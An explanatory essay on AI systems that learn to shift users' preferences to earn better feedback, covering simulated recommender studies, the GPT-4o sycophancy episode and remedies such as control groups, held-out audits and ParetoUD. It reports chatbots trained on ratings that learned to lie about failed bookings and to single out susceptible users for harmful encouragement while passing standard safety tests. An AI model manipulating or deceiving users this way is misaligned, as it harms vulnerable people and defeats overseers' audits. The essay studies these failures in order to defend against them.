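| Privileged reward | One state of mind that someone has declared correct | Depends on which Bob they pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward, which counts only a person's original evaluations, can still lead a system to influence her, even though the system gains nothing from changing those evaluations. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates the life and rates it at −10 a step. A system that maximised his initial evaluations would make him a poet and keep him one. So a tester can't solve the problem just by replacing the later choice with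 the earlier preference.

Because the paper's examples are simple and use payoffs the researchers chose, they prove only that such failures can happen. They also assume that the system's designers know every state of mind the person could reach and how she would get there, whereas real designers would have to estimate both.

### Simulated systems that learned to influence users

Earlier work used small systems and simulated users, whose preferences researchers could observe directly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would improve its score by changing its task instead of getting better at it.

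One test had a program predict two random numbers, both averaging zero, at each step. The honest prediction is always 0 for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step. A dishonest prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error at that step but removes the other number's variance at the next, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

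An ordinary learner made honest predictions because its training corrected each error separately and did not take the later benefit into account. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had made their own later targets easier to predict scored better and were kept, so dishonest predictions spread even though the scoring rule stayed the same. In a simulated news service, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Rotating learners between environments, so that none benefited from its own influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news service.

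Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences moved in response to what they saw. They deliberately made some preferences more predictable than others, so that a recommender would gain by moving people towards them. They then valued each recommender's selections by three sets of preferences:

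| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that asked users at the end would choose the recommender in the second row, even though its selections had slightly negative value when measured by those users' initial preferences.

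Feedback can mislead even if nobody's preferences change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user multiplied an item's apparent value by n^−0.8, where n was its position in the list, and chose the item with the highest result. An item with an apparent value of 0.9 in fifth place scores 0.25, so the user chooses a first-place item with an apparent value of 0.3, and the system logs this as a preference for the less valuable item.

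As the simulated systems retrained on such logs, users' behaviour became more alike with no matching gain in value, and the users who got the least value became the most alike. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing new recommenders on these logs favours those most similar to the one that produced the logs. A later choice can therefore confirm a system's estimate merely because the system chose what to put at the top of the list.

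*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots rather than recommenders. A small Llama model was trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to lie to users that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error, and to encourage drug use or violence when users said they were tempted.

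The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings and only 2% reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Recognising them was easier than it might be in real life, because the researchers had another model write hints of gullibility or dependence into the susceptible users' backgrounds. But the result shows why average ratings are a weak safeguard. Even a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

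In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later studied two newer models, again with simulated audiences. They had the models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained them on whichever version an audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. False claims in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

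El and Zou also showed one model's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. Misrepresentation in the pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% with training, so most of the extra appeal must have come from something other than lies. People judged only the pitches, so nobody knows whether they would have been happy with the products.

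### What is known about real users

Evidence from real users supports parts of this account. Randomised trials have found that using a chatbot can change whom people later choose to confide in. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Companies also train models on approval, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

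In the simulations, a system also learns to change people's preferences because people give it better scores once their preferences have changed. This is much harder to observe in a live product, where researchers can't see preferences directly and a company may change several things at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that RLHF "may reward models for manipulating users". It also cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive, so at least one part of this process is already feasible.

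Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in Claude users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise fits the concern but doesn't establish it, because changes in who gave feedback or in how much people trusted AI could also explain the rise.

### Auditing a system and training it

A company can use people's later choices to check a system and report the result, or it can train the system to produce those choices. An incentive to influence the choices arises when they determine what the system does.

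Han and colleagues used the same signal for both purposes. Their reward model predicted how likely a user was to give a heart to an answer from Meta's assistant. They first used it to score ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained to win hearts. The average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts, so the model worked very well as an audit of hearts.

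They then made predicted hearts part of the training reward. A small weight increased real hearts by 9.7%. Three times that weight produced the 28% rise described earlier but also reduced the helpfulness score more. The repetitive sign-offs came from optimizing this reward too heavily. The correlation of 0.95 had held among versions that differed for ordinary reasons, so it might not hold for answers that training had found because they scored well.

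Choosing between finished versions is a mild form of training. Suppose a company tests 50 assistants and releases the one whose users most often confirm its predictions a month later. If the assistants' real understanding of users and their influence on users vary equally and independently, half of the winner's expected lead comes from influence. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would also turn a later signal into a target. OpenAI would then need a different signal for its audits.

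### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a control group that never uses the system, as in the example of the 200 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference by the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 90 people in each group if the rates are 70% and 50%, but about 9,800 in each if the rates differ by 2 percentage points.

Influence on a small minority is even harder to detect. If a system shifts only 2% of its users, by an average of 20 percentage points each, the overall rate moves by 0.4 points, and the tester needs about 245,000 people per group to detect the change. A tester who knows what susceptible users have in common can recruit similar people and needs far fewer of them. Using a control group also deprives some people of a useful service, and they may still be influenced by it through friends or may use a rival assistant instead.

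When nobody can be kept away from the system, a tester can estimate how people's preferences would have developed without it. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of what they saw and chose, then used it to predict how their preferences would develop if they were shown a random feed. They also trained a recommender on users simulated with this model, penalising it when preferences moved away from those predictions or from where they started. This recommender got about 14% less engagement than one trained the same way without the penalty.

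The model overestimated the sum of the three valuations for the second recommender in the earlier table, at 8.9 when the true total was 6.3, though it still ranked that recommender below the third. A random feed is also an odd stand-in for life without recommendations, and it is unclear what inaction would mean for a chat assistant. It could be refusing to answer, giving only plain facts, or leaving the user to ask someone else. A person's natural development may not be good for her either, if she was already drifting towards conspiracy theories.

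Delaying the test is simpler and helps if the system's influence fades. Suppose a month of use shifts a person's choices by 20 points and half of the shift disappears each month. Three months after she stops, only 2.5 points remain. If she keeps using the system, each month adds another 20 points, and the total climbs towards 40. A delay during which people keep using the system can therefore make the test worse. Pausing use during the delay avoids this, but users lose the service while they wait, and some influence lasts for years.

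A tester can also have people make their choices outside the system, for example on a plain form that lists the options in random order. This removes defaults, reminders and the advantage of being listed first, which would correct most of the error in the simulation with fixed tastes. It does not correct for preferences that have already changed, so Bob would still ask for conspiracy theories in a public library. Filling in a form also takes more effort than tapping a screen, so fewer people will do it, and those who do may not be typical.

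Another safeguard is a second signal that developers never use in training, though it helps only if it can stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers supplied such a signal when they raised doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway.

Safety tests need to measure manipulation specifically, because standard ones can miss it. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before that training. Adding safety examples to the training improved their test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

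Keeping a signal out of training means giving up information that could improve the product. It is also hard to do for long, because if a developer revises a model after every failed audit until it passes, the audit gradually becomes a training target. Testers therefore need to replace the audit from time to time.

The strictest remedy is ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives. It allows a policy π only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

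EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the total reward that a person in state of mind θ would expect. The system must use a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat for one state of mind without being worse for another. An assistant that explained a homework problem when asked might pass, because the woman would value the explanation whether she came to love the course or left it.

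This rule forbids any action that the person would object to in some state of mind they could reach, however unreasonable that state is. For both Bob and Diana, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a conspiracy feed, but too strict for a personal trainer whom Diana could dismiss at any time.

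### Teaching and therapy are influence too

Any remedy that aims for no influence would rule out good teaching and therapy. People go to teachers and therapists to change, and sometimes their values change too. A student who takes statistics for a certificate may come to love the subject, and her teacher has done nothing wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

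Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and rewarding it for keeping them the same. They often prefer the first, because it leaves room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary changes her students but gains nothing by making them easier to please. If the school paid her according to their enthusiasm at the end of the year, she might set easier homework to raise it.

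Teaching and therapy also often have goals that people can state beforehand and someone else can check. An outside examiner can mark a student's paper, and a patient who asked for help leaving the house without panic can say whether he can now do so. An assistant that sets its own goals and asks only whether the user is satisfied with them lacks both safeguards.

A third group can help show what kind of influence occurred. Suppose another 100 people in the original example get a neutral leaflet with the same facts about the course, and 65 of them choose the course. Information then explains about 15 of the 20 points, and the remaining 5 come from how the assistant presented it. That presentation may have pressured people, or it may have given nervous beginners the encouragement they needed. The method works less well for therapy because much of the benefit may come from the relationship,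 which a leaflet can't reproduce.
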